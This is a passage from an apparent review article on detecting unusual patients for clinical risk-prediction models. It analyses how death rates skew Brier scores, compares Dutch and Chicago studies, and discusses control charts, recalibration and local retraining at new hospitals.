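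Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the Brier score was markedly worse for flagged than for unflagged patients at every hospital. AUROC also differed between the two groups. Flagged patients made up a substantial part of the cohort at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5 and a small part at Hospitals 2 and 3.

They chose the Brier score as the main measure because it is an average over patients, so a hospital's score is the weighted average of its groups' scores. AUROC doesn't have this property. Suppose that at two hospitals the model's Brier score is 0.028 on unflagged patients and 0.080 on flagged ones. If the first hospital flags 10% of its patients, its overall score is 0.033. If the second flags 40%, its overall score is 0.049, and the model looks much worse there although it does equally well on each kind of patient.

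The researchers also sorted each hospital's patients into ten equal groups by dissimilarity. Error rose with dissimilarity at all five hospitals, most clearly at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4. At Hospital 4 it climbed gradually and then jumped in the most dissimilar tenth. That tenth has about 200 patients, so the hospital's death rate of 3.9% would mean about eight deaths among them. Eight more deaths would raise the Brier score of a reasonable model from about 0.04 to about 0.07. A jump at one hospital is therefore weak evidence, but a rise at all five is less likely to be due to chance.

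Another analysis reweighted the patients at the new hospital so that, as a group, they resembled the development patients:

weight(x) = f_dev(x) / f_new(x)

Here f_dev and f_new measure how similar a record x is to the development data and to the new hospital's data. Reweighting gives more weight to kinds of patients that are common at the development hospitals but rare at the new one. Four hospitals had a gap between internal and external performance, and reweighting shrank or removed it at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4. The researchers conclude that the gap at these three came mostly from a different mix of patients and that the model still works for the patients it was built for.

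The gap persisted at Hospital 5, and they suspect concept shift. After reweighting, 2.8% of its patients died, against 3.4% at the development hospitals. But a lower death rate improves the Brier score, all else equal, and overestimating everyone's risk by 0.6 percentage points adds only 0.006², or about 0.00004, to it. A general fall in risk therefore would not explain a worse score at Hospital 5, which would require a change in which patients die. Hospital 5 also had only about 45 deaths, so its lower rate could be due to chance.

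Mohammad Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), reports that predictions also got worse for OOD patients in two other applications, benchmarking intensive care units and predicting falls. The public abstract gives no figures, and the full text is under embargo until July 2028.

Benchmarking compares a unit's deaths with the number a model predicts, so errors on unusual patients can do harm even if no doctor acts on any prediction. Suppose a unit treats 900 ordinary patients and 100 unusual ones. The model correctly predicts a 5% risk of death for the ordinary patients, but it predicts 8% for the unusual ones, whose risk with average care is 12%. In total, it predicts 45 + 8 = 53 deaths, and the unit has 45 + 12 = 57. The unit appears to have about 8% too many deaths, although its care is average.

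### How the death rate moves the Brier score

The Dutch comparison has a problem, which is that the Brier score rises with the death rate even if the model is just as good. Take a group in which a fraction p of patients die, and a model that gives everyone the average risk p. Each patient who dies adds (1 − p)² to the total and each survivor adds p², so the mean is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

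A model that predicts a group's death rate for every patient in it has a Brier score of 0.029 if 3% of the group die and 0.074 if 8% die. The second score is about two and a half times as bad, although the model does not distinguish between individual patients in either group.

These figures could fit the Dutch data. If 8% of a flagged tenth of patients died and 2.8% of the rest did, the overall death rate would be 3.3%, the actual rate in the five hospitals. The study does not give separate death rates for flagged and unflagged patients, so readers cannot subtract this effect from its result. The effect is likely to be present, because some of the 15 inputs record conditions that are both rare and dangerous. Only 0.3% of the patients were in a critical state before the procedure, and 1.8% had had a recent heart attack. An autoencoder trained on so few of these patients may reconstruct their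 records badly.

The reweighting result is ambiguous in the same way. Hospitals 3 and 4 had the highest death rates of the five. Giving less weight to their unusual patients would improve the Brier score if the model predicts badly for these patients, but also if they are simply more likely to die.

A common remedy is to divide by the score of the average-risk prediction:

skill = 1 − Brier / (p(1 − p))

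Suppose the Brier score is 0.026 for unflagged patients, 3% of whom die, and 0.066 for flagged patients, 8% of whom die. The skill is then 0.11 for unflagged patients and 0.10 for flagged patients, so the model improves on predicting the group's average risk by about the same proportion in both groups. A hospital that withheld the flagged predictions because of their higher Brier score would lose useful predictions for the group at higher risk.

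### Unusual patients are often sicker

Namvar, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *STREAM*, give a sense of how large the difference in death rates can be. They followed 158,294 intensive care admissions from eICU, a database of many US hospitals, and 84,517 from the Boston database MIMIC-IV. They described each patient by 26 routine measurements, taken several times on the first day and less often after that. The researchers derived five typical physiological states from changes in the eICU population over time. At each time point, they assigned the patient to the state with the nearest center by Mahalanobis distance and checked whether the patient was inside that state's 95% boundary.

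Namvar and colleagues call patients state outliers if they spent less than a tenth of their stay inside the boundary. In eICU, 37.6% of these patients died in intensive care, against 2.3% of patients who were inside it nearly all the time. When the researchers applied the same states to the Boston patients, the figures were 33.5% and 3.2%. In all five states, mortality fell steadily as patients spent more time inside the boundary. The researchers explain that several mildly abnormal values can add up to put a patient far from the center, even if no single test is severely abnormal.

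In the Boston data, the average-risk prediction has a Brier score of 0.22 for the state outliers and 0.03 for the other group. A model that improved on this prediction by the same proportion in both groups would still have a far worse Brier score on the state outliers. Part of the difference in deaths arises because outliers are defined over the whole stay. A dying patient's measurements move away from typical values as she deteriorates, so some patients were outliers because they were dying. A flag on the first day should therefore be a weaker warning of death.

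Being flagged was strongly associated with death in hospital in the records that Burkhart and colleagues used. Among the Boston test admissions, 10.7% of the flagged patients died in hospital, compared with 1.4% of the others. In Chicago the figures were 4.0% and 1.5%. At both hospitals, a higher anomaly score was also associated with more deaths and more long stays after adjusting for two measures of how far a patient's representation moved during the first day.

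An anomaly score can therefore help predict the outcome. Namvar and colleagues added distances from the state centers to a mortality model. At every time point, this model outperformed one that used only the raw measurements, and at 72 hours the distance was its most important input. A doctor who treats the flag only as a reason to distrust the prediction would miss that the flag itself suggests a higher risk.

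### Comparing patients at the same predicted risk

AUROC avoids the problem with death rates because it compares patients who died with patients who survived, regardless of how many died. In Boston, the average-risk prediction would have a Brier score of 0.096 for flagged patients and 0.014 for the others, but the model's AUROC for death was almost the same, at 0.869 for flagged patients and 0.877 for the others.

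AUROC depends on how much risk varies within a group. Suppose a model predicts every patient's true risk exactly. In one group, half the patients have a risk of 1% and half a risk of 20%. In another, half have a risk of 8% and half a risk of 13%. The average risk is 10.5% in both groups, but the AUROC is 0.75 in the first and 0.57 in the second. A group of flagged patients who are all similarly ill can therefore have a low AUROC even if the model predicts their risks accurately.

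The same effect explains why the AUROC for death in the whole Boston test set was 0.902, higher than in either group. The whole set also contains pairs of a flagged patient who died and an unflagged one who survived, which are easy to rank because the flagged patients are much sicker. Splitting patients by a flag that tracks severity removes these pairs, so a lower AUROC within each group does not mean that the model has got worse.

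The comparison is also difficult when few flagged patients die. If one of the Dutch hospitals flagged 220 patients and 18 of them died, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 would be about 0.07. A 0.1 difference in AUROC between flagged and unflagged patients at that hospital could easily be due to chance.

A fairer test is to compare flagged and unflagged patients with the same predicted risk. Among 500 flagged patients with a predicted risk of about 8%, we would expect about 40 deaths. If 60 die and the death rate among unflagged patients with the same prediction is close to 8%, the model underestimates risk for flagged patients in particular. The excess of 20 deaths is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This test isolates the model's own error, the (f − r)² term in the earlier breakdown of expected squared error, from the effect of the group's death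 rate. Avati and colleagues made a related comparison of predicted risks with observed death rates in older patients. The Dutch study reports Brier scores and AUROCs, and the Chicago study reports only AUROCs, so neither shows how far the predicted risks of flagged patients were from their true risks.

The Boston model may well overestimate the risk of death for flagged patients in Chicago. About one in ten of the flagged patients it learned from died, compared with one in 25 of those flagged in Chicago. If the model treats the two groups as alike, its predicted risks for the Chicago patients may be more than twice as high as they should be. The model's AUROC for death among flagged Chicago patients, 0.874, would not reveal this, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk.

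### Judging a detector by the model's errors

Most research on detectors does not measure the model's errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticizes this in work on image classifiers, as Guérin and colleagues also did. Papers usually present OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, but they test whether the detector can identify which dataset an image came from.

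Jaeger and colleagues propose scoring detectors by the errors among accepted predictions. The evaluator sorts the predictions by the detector's score and accepts more and more of them, starting with the most trusted. At each step, coverage is the share of all predictions accepted, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. The average risk over all steps is the area under the risk–coverage curve, and lower is better.

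Suppose a classifier makes five predictions, two of them wrong, and the detector ranks them from most to least reliable in the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The risk at each step is the share of predictions so far that are wrong. The five risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. A detector that ranked both wrong predictions last would have risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.13.

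The area under the risk–coverage curve also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Some methods change the classifier to get better confidence scores. If the change causes additional mistakes that are easy to spot, the AUROC for separating mistakes from correct answers goes up even though the whole system has got worse. The area under the risk–coverage curve does not improve in this case, because the extra mistakes raise the risk at high coverage.

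Jaeger and colleagues compared how well methods from several research communities find a classifier's errors. They tested kinds of shift that earlier work had tested separately, including corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. The best method overall was a simple baseline, the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, and detectors built to find outliers did not beat it.

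Their measure must be changed to suit risk predictions. A mortality model has no plainly wrong answers, so one would average the squared error of the accepted predictions, which again rewards refusing predictions for sick patients. Suppose 900 patients have a true risk of 2.8% and 100 flagged patients have a true risk of 8%, and the model predicts these risks exactly. The Brier score for all patients is 0.032. Refusing the flagged predictions lowers it to 0.027, an improvement of about 15%, although every predicted risk was correct. The simple baseline has the same fault, because a mortality model's least confident predictions are usually for the patients in most danger.

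Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept the criticism but question the use of a single score. They give each input an outlier score and a confidence score, and accept the prediction only if both scores pass their own thresholds. They evaluate this with F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are correct against the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and gets right.

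For example, suppose a classifier is given 900 familiar images, of which it classifies 810 correctly, and 100 OOD images. Without an outlier detector, F1 is 0.85. A detector that removes 80 of the OOD images and 45 familiar ones, 40 of them correctly classified, raises F1 to 0.87. If the OOD images look more like the training data and the detector removes only 15 of them along with the same 45 familiar images, F1 falls to 0.84, and the hospital or company would do better without the detector.

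This agrees with what Li and colleagues found on a standard set of image benchmarks. Using an outlier score along with the classifier's confidence helped a lot when the OOD images were far from the training data and little when they were near. By this measure, two scores can never do worse than either one alone, because the measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, and one threshold can always be set so low that everything passes. A hospital has to fix its thresholds before it knows the outcomes, so it has no such guarantee.

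They also count every accepted OOD input as an error, even though predicted risks for patients from another hospital can still be accurate.

### Excluding unfamiliar slides in pathology

In at least one medical application, removing flagged cases made the remaining predictions more accurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, distinguished two common kinds of lung cancer on microscope slides. They trained on one public collection of 941 slides and used another of 1,306 as the outside cohort. Their system, TRUECAM, adds an uncertainty estimate to an existing image model and discards the parts of a slide that would confuse the model.

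It also uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases. If the set contains both cancers, the system leaves the decision to a pathologist. The guarantee holds only if new slides come from the same distribution as the calibration slides.

One test mixed familiar cancer slides with an equal number of out-of-distribution (OOD) slides, simulating a laboratory that submits non-cancerous tissue by mistake. The system was meant to include the correct answer in its output for 95% of slides. Without outlier detection, it did so for only 47.7%. This is close to the expected 47.5%, half of 95%, because neither of the two possible answers is correct for a slide without cancer. With a threshold that caught 98% of the OOD slides, the figure rose to 93.1%, but the system also rejected 13.1% of the familiar slides.

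The second test is closer to the hospital problem because the slides in the outside cohort showed the same two cancers as the training slides. Zhang and colleagues removed the outside slides that scored above a threshold that rejects 20% of familiar slides. Accuracy and AUROC were higher on the remaining slides, and stricter thresholds raised them further. The death-rate problem does not affect this test, since the error is a wrong diagnosis and the two cancers were almost equally common in the outside cohort.

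However, the score that did this is not a distance from the training data. For the image model in this test, the best outlier score was

score = 1 − (1/N) Σ maxₖ p(k | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is one of the N small tiles into which the software cuts a slide and p(k | xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to cancer type k. This is the model's average lack of confidence in its own answers, almost the baseline that did best for Jaeger and colleagues. The score from the uncertainty estimate separated familiar from OOD slides less well, with an AUROC of 0.910 against 0.960. With two larger pathology models the order reversed. The result is good evidence that a hospital can find errors by looking at a classifier's confidence on outside cases, but it says less about an isolation forest that never sees the prediction.

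### When whole years differ

Comparing time periods is another way to test the link between unusual data and poor predictions. Fernández-Narro and colleagues divided 239,246 Boston admissions by year, over twelve years. They trained models to predict death in hospital on each year separately, then tested every model on every year. Models did better on years from the same side of the change in diagnosis codes as their training year than on years from the other side.

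To check whether the data alone could have revealed this, the researchers grouped the years twice, once using only how similar the records were and once using how similarly the models performed. Both groupings split the years into an early and a late group, and the split points differed by at most a year or so. The records split between 2014 and 2015, for example, while the random forests' ability to find the patients who died split between 2013 and 2014. For most measures of performance, unrelated groupings would match this closely about 2 to 3% of the time.

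That probability makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The twelve years contain one large change, and any two quantities that drift over time will tend to split into an early and a late half. The database also disguises dates, so the researchers could place an admission only to within about a year. They repeated the analysis with the original three-year periods and reached the same conclusions.

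The study supports using a shift in the data as an early sign that a model may need checking, which is useful because detecting the shift requires no outcomes from the new period. But the shift can't identify which patients have poor predictions. Some of the change was concept shift, which also affects patients whose records look ordinary.

### Why the Dutch and Chicago results differ

| | Dutch valve patients | Chicago admissions |
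|---|---|---|
| Model | logistic regression on 15 chart variables | logistic regression on a learned representation |
| Detector | autoencoder on the chart variables | isolation forest on the representation |
| Difference from home | other hospitals in one national registry | another city, during the pandemic |
| Main measure | Brier score | AUROC |
| Death rate | 3.3% within 30 days | 2.7% in hospital |
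| Flagged compared with unflagged | markedly worse at all five hospitals | about equal (0.874 and 0.856 for death) |

The choice of measure probably accounts for much of the disagreement. In Chicago, 4.0% of flagged and 1.5% of unflagged patients died, so predicting each group's average risk for everyone in it would give Brier scores of 0.038 and 0.015. If Burkhart and colleagues had reported Brier scores, the flagged patients would almost certainly have looked much worse in Chicago too. But the measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because the Dutch groups also differed in AUROC.

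A flag also means something different in each study. The Dutch detector scores the same 15 variables that the model uses to predict, and most of them describe the patient's health. The model is a logistic regression, so an extreme value in one of these variables shifts the predicted risk, whether or not the variable's relationship to the outcome still holds that far out. In Chicago, the forest scores a representation of everything that staff recorded on the first day, which can be unusual in ways that hardly affect the predicted risk.

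The flag was also less closely tied to illness in Chicago than in Boston. In Chicago, 20% of flagged patients and 9% of the others had been in intensive care within a day, compared with 87% and 8% in Boston. Flagged Chicago records averaged 463 tokens and unflagged ones 352, so some flags may reflect little more than the length of the record.

The comparison also depends on how far the whole cohort has shifted. The Dutch hospitals perform the same procedure and report it to the same registry. By the autoencoder's measure, the unflagged patients there resemble the development patients, even at the three hospitals where the flagged share is substantial. In Chicago the whole cohort had shifted. Even the unflagged patients had first-day records more than five times as long as those of unflagged patients in Boston, and 66% of them were African American, compared with 17% in Boston. Comparing flagged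 and unflagged patients in Chicago therefore means comparing two unfamiliar groups. If the model predicts equally badly for both, the flag will appear useless, even though flagging the whole cohort would have been justified.

That seems to have happened with intensive care. The AUROC for later admission was 0.51 for flagged and 0.56 for unflagged patients in Chicago, compared with 0.88 and 0.79 at the hospital where the model was trained. Local policy and the supply of beds affect who goes to intensive care, so the relationship between record and outcome had probably changed for everyone. Training on a small sample of Chicago admissions raised the AUROC to about 0.76 in both groups, which fits this explanation. The detector could not have picked up such a change, and predictions were poor for unflagged patients too. The detector also missed the poorly predicted emergency admissions in Boston.

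Deaths within 30 days of a valve replacement depend less on local policy, so concept shift is less likely to confound the Dutch comparison. Predictions may well be worse for the unusual patients, but the published Brier scores can't separate the model's errors from a higher death rate. The researchers could settle this with data they already have, by calculating death rates for flagged and unflagged patients and comparing the two groups at equal predicted risk.

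## What a hospital can do with a flag

When a detector flags a patient, staff can withhold the predicted risk, show it with a warning, or send the case to someone for review. If the share of flagged patients rises over weeks, the hospital can treat this as a warning about the model, check predictions against local outcomes, and train the model on the hospital's own records. Researchers have tested these cohort-level responses much more than the responses to single patients.

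### Withholding the prediction

The simplest response is to withhold the model's prediction, which puts the flagged patients at a disadvantage. Burkhart and colleagues describe the makeup of the flagged and unflagged test admissions in Boston, which is enough to calculate each group's flag rate. For example, women made up 43.5% of the 7,811 flagged admissions and 54.3% of the 82,429 unflagged ones, so the forest flagged about 3,400 of 48,200 admissions of women, or 7.1%.

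| Boston test admissions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All | 8.7% |
| Men | 10.5% |
| Women | 7.1% |
| White patients | 8.6% |
| Black patients | 5.9% |
| Hispanic patients | 6.3% |
| Race unknown or other | 13.4% |
| In intensive care within 24 hours | 52% |
| On a ventilator within 24 hours | 81% |
| Died in hospital | 42% |

If the hospital withheld every flagged prediction, doctors would have no predicted risk for 42% of the patients who went on to die. The model ranked flagged patients by risk of death almost as well as it ranked the others, so most of the withheld predictions would have been useful.

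If a hospital withheld predictions for flagged patients, men would lose theirs about one and a half times as often as women, and Black patients would lose theirs least often. It isn't obvious who would be better off. Black patients would keep more of any help the predictions give doctors, but they would get less protection if the model is unreliable for unusual patients.

The rates most likely differ because some groups had a larger share of patients in intensive care, but Burkhart and colleagues do not break down intensive care by sex or race. The amount of testing could also matter, because flagged records in Boston averaged 467 tokens and unflagged ones 62. If staff order fewer tests for one group, its records will be shorter and the forest will probably flag them less often, however ill the patients are. In Chicago, where the forest flagged nearly half of all admissions, the rates were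 much closer together, at 49% for men, 47% for women and 48% for Black patients.

Withholding predictions can also create or widen a gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose the model makes bad predictions for 100 patients in each of two groups of 1,000. If the detector flags 80 of them in one group and 20 in the other, withholding leaves 20 bad predictions in the first group and 80 in the second. The remaining predictions are better on average, but the second group now gets four times as many bad ones as the first. A hospital would notice this only if it compared predictions with outcomes separately for each group.

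### Warnings and case review

A warning leaves the prediction in place, so a mistaken flag does less harm. But a doctor can do little with a warning that only identifies the patient as unlike the training data, because it doesn't show whether the predicted risk is too high or too low, or which of several predicted outcomes to doubt. In Boston, the warning would mostly appear for patients the doctor already knows are severely ill.

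A hospital with enough outcomes from past flagged patients can write a better warning. For example, if 12% of those whose predicted risk of death was about 8% died, the warning can show the 12% next to the prediction so the doctor can adjust for the difference.

Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes showing doctors a group of similar past patients and what happened to them. In Zheng's example, a kidney specialist who sees a rising creatinine level thinks about which earlier patients with the same illnesses and the same trend developed kidney injury. A foundation model already places similar patients near each other, but the hospital's software normally shows only a risk. For a flagged patient, the display could show that the matches are few or not very close. It would also let the doctor reject a poor match, which an anomaly score does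 not allow. Zheng offers this as a framework with hypotheses to test. The display is also limited in a new hospital, because if the similar patients all come from Boston, their outcomes reflect Boston's policies, including who gets an intensive care bed.

Reviewing flagged cases takes staff time. The Boston data contain about 97 admissions per day from 2008 to 2019, counting only stays of at least a day, and the forest flagged about nine of them a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take an hour and a half a day. In Chicago the same forest flagged nearly 40 admissions a day, which would take more than six hours to review. The reviewer would also have to find the unusual item in each record without help from the forest, because it splits on learned numbers that have no clinical meaning.

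### Control charts for a stream of patients

A single anomaly score is noisy, but the average over a day's admissions is much steadier. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) used this to build an alarm in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They adapted control charts, which factories use to distinguish ordinary variation from a real change in a process. They worked with medical images, but the method needs only one number per case, so it would also work with anomaly scores for patient records.

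The chart starts from a reference. A neural network turns each training image into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists serves as the reference m. The score of an image with list z is its cosine similarity to m, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated:

cos(z, m) = (z · m) / (‖z‖ ‖m‖)

The detector flags a single image if its score falls outside μ ± 3σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of this score over the training images. If the scores follow a bell curve, it flags about 3 in 1,000 ordinary images.

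To monitor a stream, Zamzmi and colleagues average each day's scores into one number, xᵢ for day i, and keep two running totals:

S⁺ᵢ = max(0, S⁺ᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

S⁻ᵢ = min(0, S⁻ᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ + k)

μ₀ is the expected daily average, and k is an allowance, often σ/2, that keeps small random deviations from adding up. The chart raises an alarm when S⁺ rises above a threshold h, commonly 4σ, or S⁻ falls below −h. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

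Suppose a hospital's average isolation forest score is normally 0.450 and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.010. Then k is 0.005 and h is 0.040. After a change in the patients or their records, the first six days might look like this:

| Day | Average score | Added to S⁺ | S⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.468 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.459 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
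| 4 | 0.471 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.457 | 0.002 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 0.466 | 0.011 | 0.046 |

No single day comes near the upper 3σ limit of 0.480, but the running total passes 0.040 on the sixth day.

If daily averages are independent and follow a bell curve, CUSUM detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 8 days on average, compared with about 44 days for 3σ limits. CUSUM also raises more false alarms, about one every 168 days compared with one every 370. Hospital days are not independent, and weekend patients get fewer kinds of blood test, so a hospital would need to compare weekends with weekends. It should also calculate σ from daily averages, because an average over 100 patients varies only about a tenth as much as individual scores.

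Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In one test, images from other viewing angles made up 0 to 1% of a stream of cross-sectional CT images in the first month and 3 to 5% in the second. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The 3σ chart of daily averages flagged day 34 but then showed most later days as normal. In another test, the share of images that were not chest X-rays rose to between 2 and 4%. CUSUM detected the change the same day, while the 3σ chart only drifted toward its limit.

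The test with children's X-rays shows best why a hospital might monitor the stream of images instead of acting on single flags. The detector caught 85.4% of the children's images and correctly passed 85.1% of the adult ones. On a day with 4 children's images among 100, it would flag about 18 images, 14 of them from adults. Staff would probably not want to review every flag. CUSUM still detected the change quickly, although it also raised some false alarms before it.

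These results probably overstate the method's performance, because the streams were artificial, with a sudden, known change, and the CT network had learned from labeled examples of the same kinds of image that it later had to detect. The results also depended heavily on the choice of representation. With features from an autoencoder, which needs no labels, the 3σ rule caught 91% of the images that were not chest X-rays but only 1.4% of the CT images from other angles. An EHR foundation model also trains without labels, so a hospital can't assume that the model's representations are sensitive to every change that matters.

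A hospital can plot the daily share of admissions that are flagged on the same kind of chart. With 97 admissions a day and a normal share of 8.7%, chance alone moves the daily share by about 3 percentage points. A jump to Chicago's 48% would be obvious on the first day, and CUSUM would take a little under two weeks to detect a rise to 11%.

The alarm doesn't identify the cause. Zamzmi and colleagues note that a shift detected when children's images arrive could equally come from a different site or scanner, and they did not test any corrective action. Staff would have to look for a new laboratory test, a change in coding or a new group of patients, then check whether the predictions had got worse.

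### Checking predictions against local outcomes

Patient outcomes can show things an anomaly score can't, including whether concept shift has occurred, but a hospital has to wait for them. At Chicago's death rate of 2.7%, it takes about 3,700 admissions to observe 100 deaths. With that many deaths, an estimated AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the hospital could detect a drop of 0.1 but not one of 0.03.

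A Dutch example shows why a hospital shouldn't wait for a flag before doing this. In *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023) tested Pacmed Critical, a commercial tool that predicts readmission or death within seven days of discharge, to help doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care. Its developers trained it on records from a university hospital in Amsterdam, where it reached an AUROC of 0.78. At the university hospital in Leiden, its AUROC was 0.72 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.76) on patients from 2018 and 2019.

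The two hospitals are in the same country and provide similar care. Their patients' average ages were 63 and 62, and about 70% at each had received drugs to support the heart or blood pressure. Staff recorded some measurements more often at one hospital than at the other, and Leiden had more planned surgery. De Hond and colleagues suspect that differences in the recorded variables and the hospitals' practices caused the drop, but they could not identify which ones. A hospital that judged the model only by how similar its patients looked to those in the training data might well have approved it.

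The easiest repair is recalibration, which corrects the model's predicted risks without changing the model. De Hond and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted risk with the outcome rate observed among patients with similar predictions and never gives a higher prediction a lower corrected risk. The predicted risks had been poorly calibrated, but after recalibration they matched the observed rates well. Recalibration can't improve the ranking of patients, though.

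The Leiden team retrained the model on their own records from 2011 to 2015, which raised the AUROC on the later patients to 0.79. Adding records from 2016 and 2017 did not change it. The team also added variables that the original model lacked, such as measures of disease severity, so the improvement didn't come from local records alone.

They then estimated what the improvement would be worth to doctors, using net benefit:

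net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of patients whom the model correctly identifies as likely to be readmitted or die, FP is the number it identifies wrongly, and n is the total. The threshold t is the risk at which a doctor would keep the patient in intensive care. At t = 5%, one missed patient counts as much as 19 unnecessarily long stays. The retrained model had a net benefit of 0.035 at this threshold, equivalent to catching 35 patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The original model, after recalibration for Leiden, had about 0.03. At a threshold of 10%, the retrained model had 0.015 and the recalibrated model 0.01. Recalibration therefore gave most of the benefit at the lower threshold, and retraining added the equivalent of about 5 patients per 1,000 at each threshold.

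Even after retraining, the model had a lower AUROC for internal medicine patients (0.62) than for surgical patients (0.79), who made up most of the cohort. The interval for internal medicine ran from 0.44 to 0.79, so the model could be anything from useless to good for those patients. A hospital might do better to attach warnings to specialties with poor or unproven results than to patients with high anomaly scores.

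### Training the model on local records

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared ways of adapting a model to a new site, where it had to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The data were 216,536 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Swiss hospital database HiRID. The table gives the AUROC of one type of neural network when it was trained elsewhere and used unchanged, and when it was trained only on records from the new site.

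| New site | Trained elsewhere, unchanged | Trained on 5% of local stays | Trained on all local stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID (model from eICU) | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.748 |
| MIMIC-IV (model from HiRID) | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| eICU (model from HiRID) | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.702 |

When a hospital has little data, a model trained elsewhere usually outperforms one trained on the hospital's own records. In HiRID, 5% of the training data is about 1,200 stays, of which perhaps 75 involved sepsis. With tens of thousands of stays, the locally trained model is clearly better.

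Most hospitals fall between these extremes or would like to combine both sources. The study found that the best strategy depended on how many local stays were available:

- Up to 8,000 stays, the best approach was to start from the borrowed model and train all of its layers further on local data.
- Between 8,000 and 32,000, domain adaptation did best. It trains on both hospitals' records at once and adds a penalty when the network represents the two groups of patients differently.
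- Above 32,000, training on the pooled data or only on local data did best.

Updating only the last layers of the borrowed model, a common shortcut, did consistently worse. In the sepsis study, "fine-tuning" means this shortcut, but Burkhart and colleagues appear to use the word for further training of the whole model. They trained the Boston model further on about 7,000 Chicago admissions, which raised its AUROC for later admission to intensive care from close to guessing to about 0.76. This gain is consistent with the sepsis study's results. The thresholds of 8,000 and 32,000 are rough, since each ranking averages only twelve scores per strategy. A hospital with a rarer outcome would probably need more stays.

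Domain adaptation has an awkward side effect for outlier detection. Its loss is

total loss = loss on old site + loss on new site + λ · (distance between the two sets of representations)

The last term pushes the new hospital's representations toward the old ones. An isolation forest fitted to the old site's representations would then flag fewer new patients even if the predictions had not improved, so a fall in the flagged share doesn't prove that the training worked. Other kinds of further training also change the representations, so the hospital has to refit the detector and choose a new threshold.

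These methods all need outcome labels from the new site. In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) had already tested a way to use unlabeled records as well. They started with a foundation model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients and continued its original training on local records, once at a children's hospital in Toronto and once with the Boston data. They then fitted predictors for eight tasks. The adapted model needed less than 1% of the labeled examples to match a conventional model trained on all of them. It also needed 60 to 90% less data than a foundation model built locally from scratch. A hospital could therefore begin adapting a model before it knows its patients' outcomes, though it would still need outcomes to check the result.

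Some hospitals may not need to change the foundation model. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used a Stanford model unchanged on 81,371 admissions to a hospital in Pavia, Italy, and trained only the final predictor on Italian data. The best predictor explained about 70% of the variation in length of stay on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.705). Much of this accuracy may come from telling departments apart, because the median stay was 2 days in surgery and 22 in rehabilitation. Within departments the model did much worse, with an R² of 0.33 in rehabilitation and 0.16 in oncology. Predictors based on simple counts of codes did slightly better in both, at 0.36 and 0.17.

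The Italian study also shows how preparing data for a model trained elsewhere can hide unfamiliar patients. The Stanford model has a vocabulary of 26,249 codes, and Nicora and colleagues replaced Italian codes outside it with equivalent or more general ones where possible. They matched 98% of the diagnosis codes but only 36% of the drug codes. A drug without a match never reaches the model, so a detector on the representation cannot flag a patient for taking it. The share of a hospital's codes that have no match is therefore worth reporting next to the share of records flagged, and it can be calculated without outcomes or a detector.

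### Rules and experience in live use

Regulators have not always required the checks that revealed the problem in Leiden. Pacmed Critical had a CE mark, the European Union's certification that a product meets its safety requirements. De Hond and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers needed no evidence of performance at outside hospitals for either a CE mark or FDA approval. They cite a study that found reports of evaluation at more than one site for fewer than a third of FDA-approved machine learning models. Hospitals buying such a tool had to do the local check themselves.

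US hospitals widely adopted a commercial sepsis model before an outside evaluation found an AUROC of only 0.63. During COVID-19, one hospital withdrew its sepsis algorithm after the algorithm's daily alerts jumped, which was a cruder warning than an anomaly score. A chart of daily alerts would have caught that change, and it takes almost no extra work to run alongside a chart of anomaly scores.

It is still unknown whether flags on single patients help doctors. The net benefit in Leiden assumes that doctors would have followed the model, and Zamzmi and colleagues did not use a real stream of patients. According to the sepsis study, researchers can best measure the burden of alarms and the timing of treatment by following a model in use. The same applies to flags, so a hospital could show them on some wards and record them silently on others, then compare how often doctors changed a decision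 and how the patients fared.
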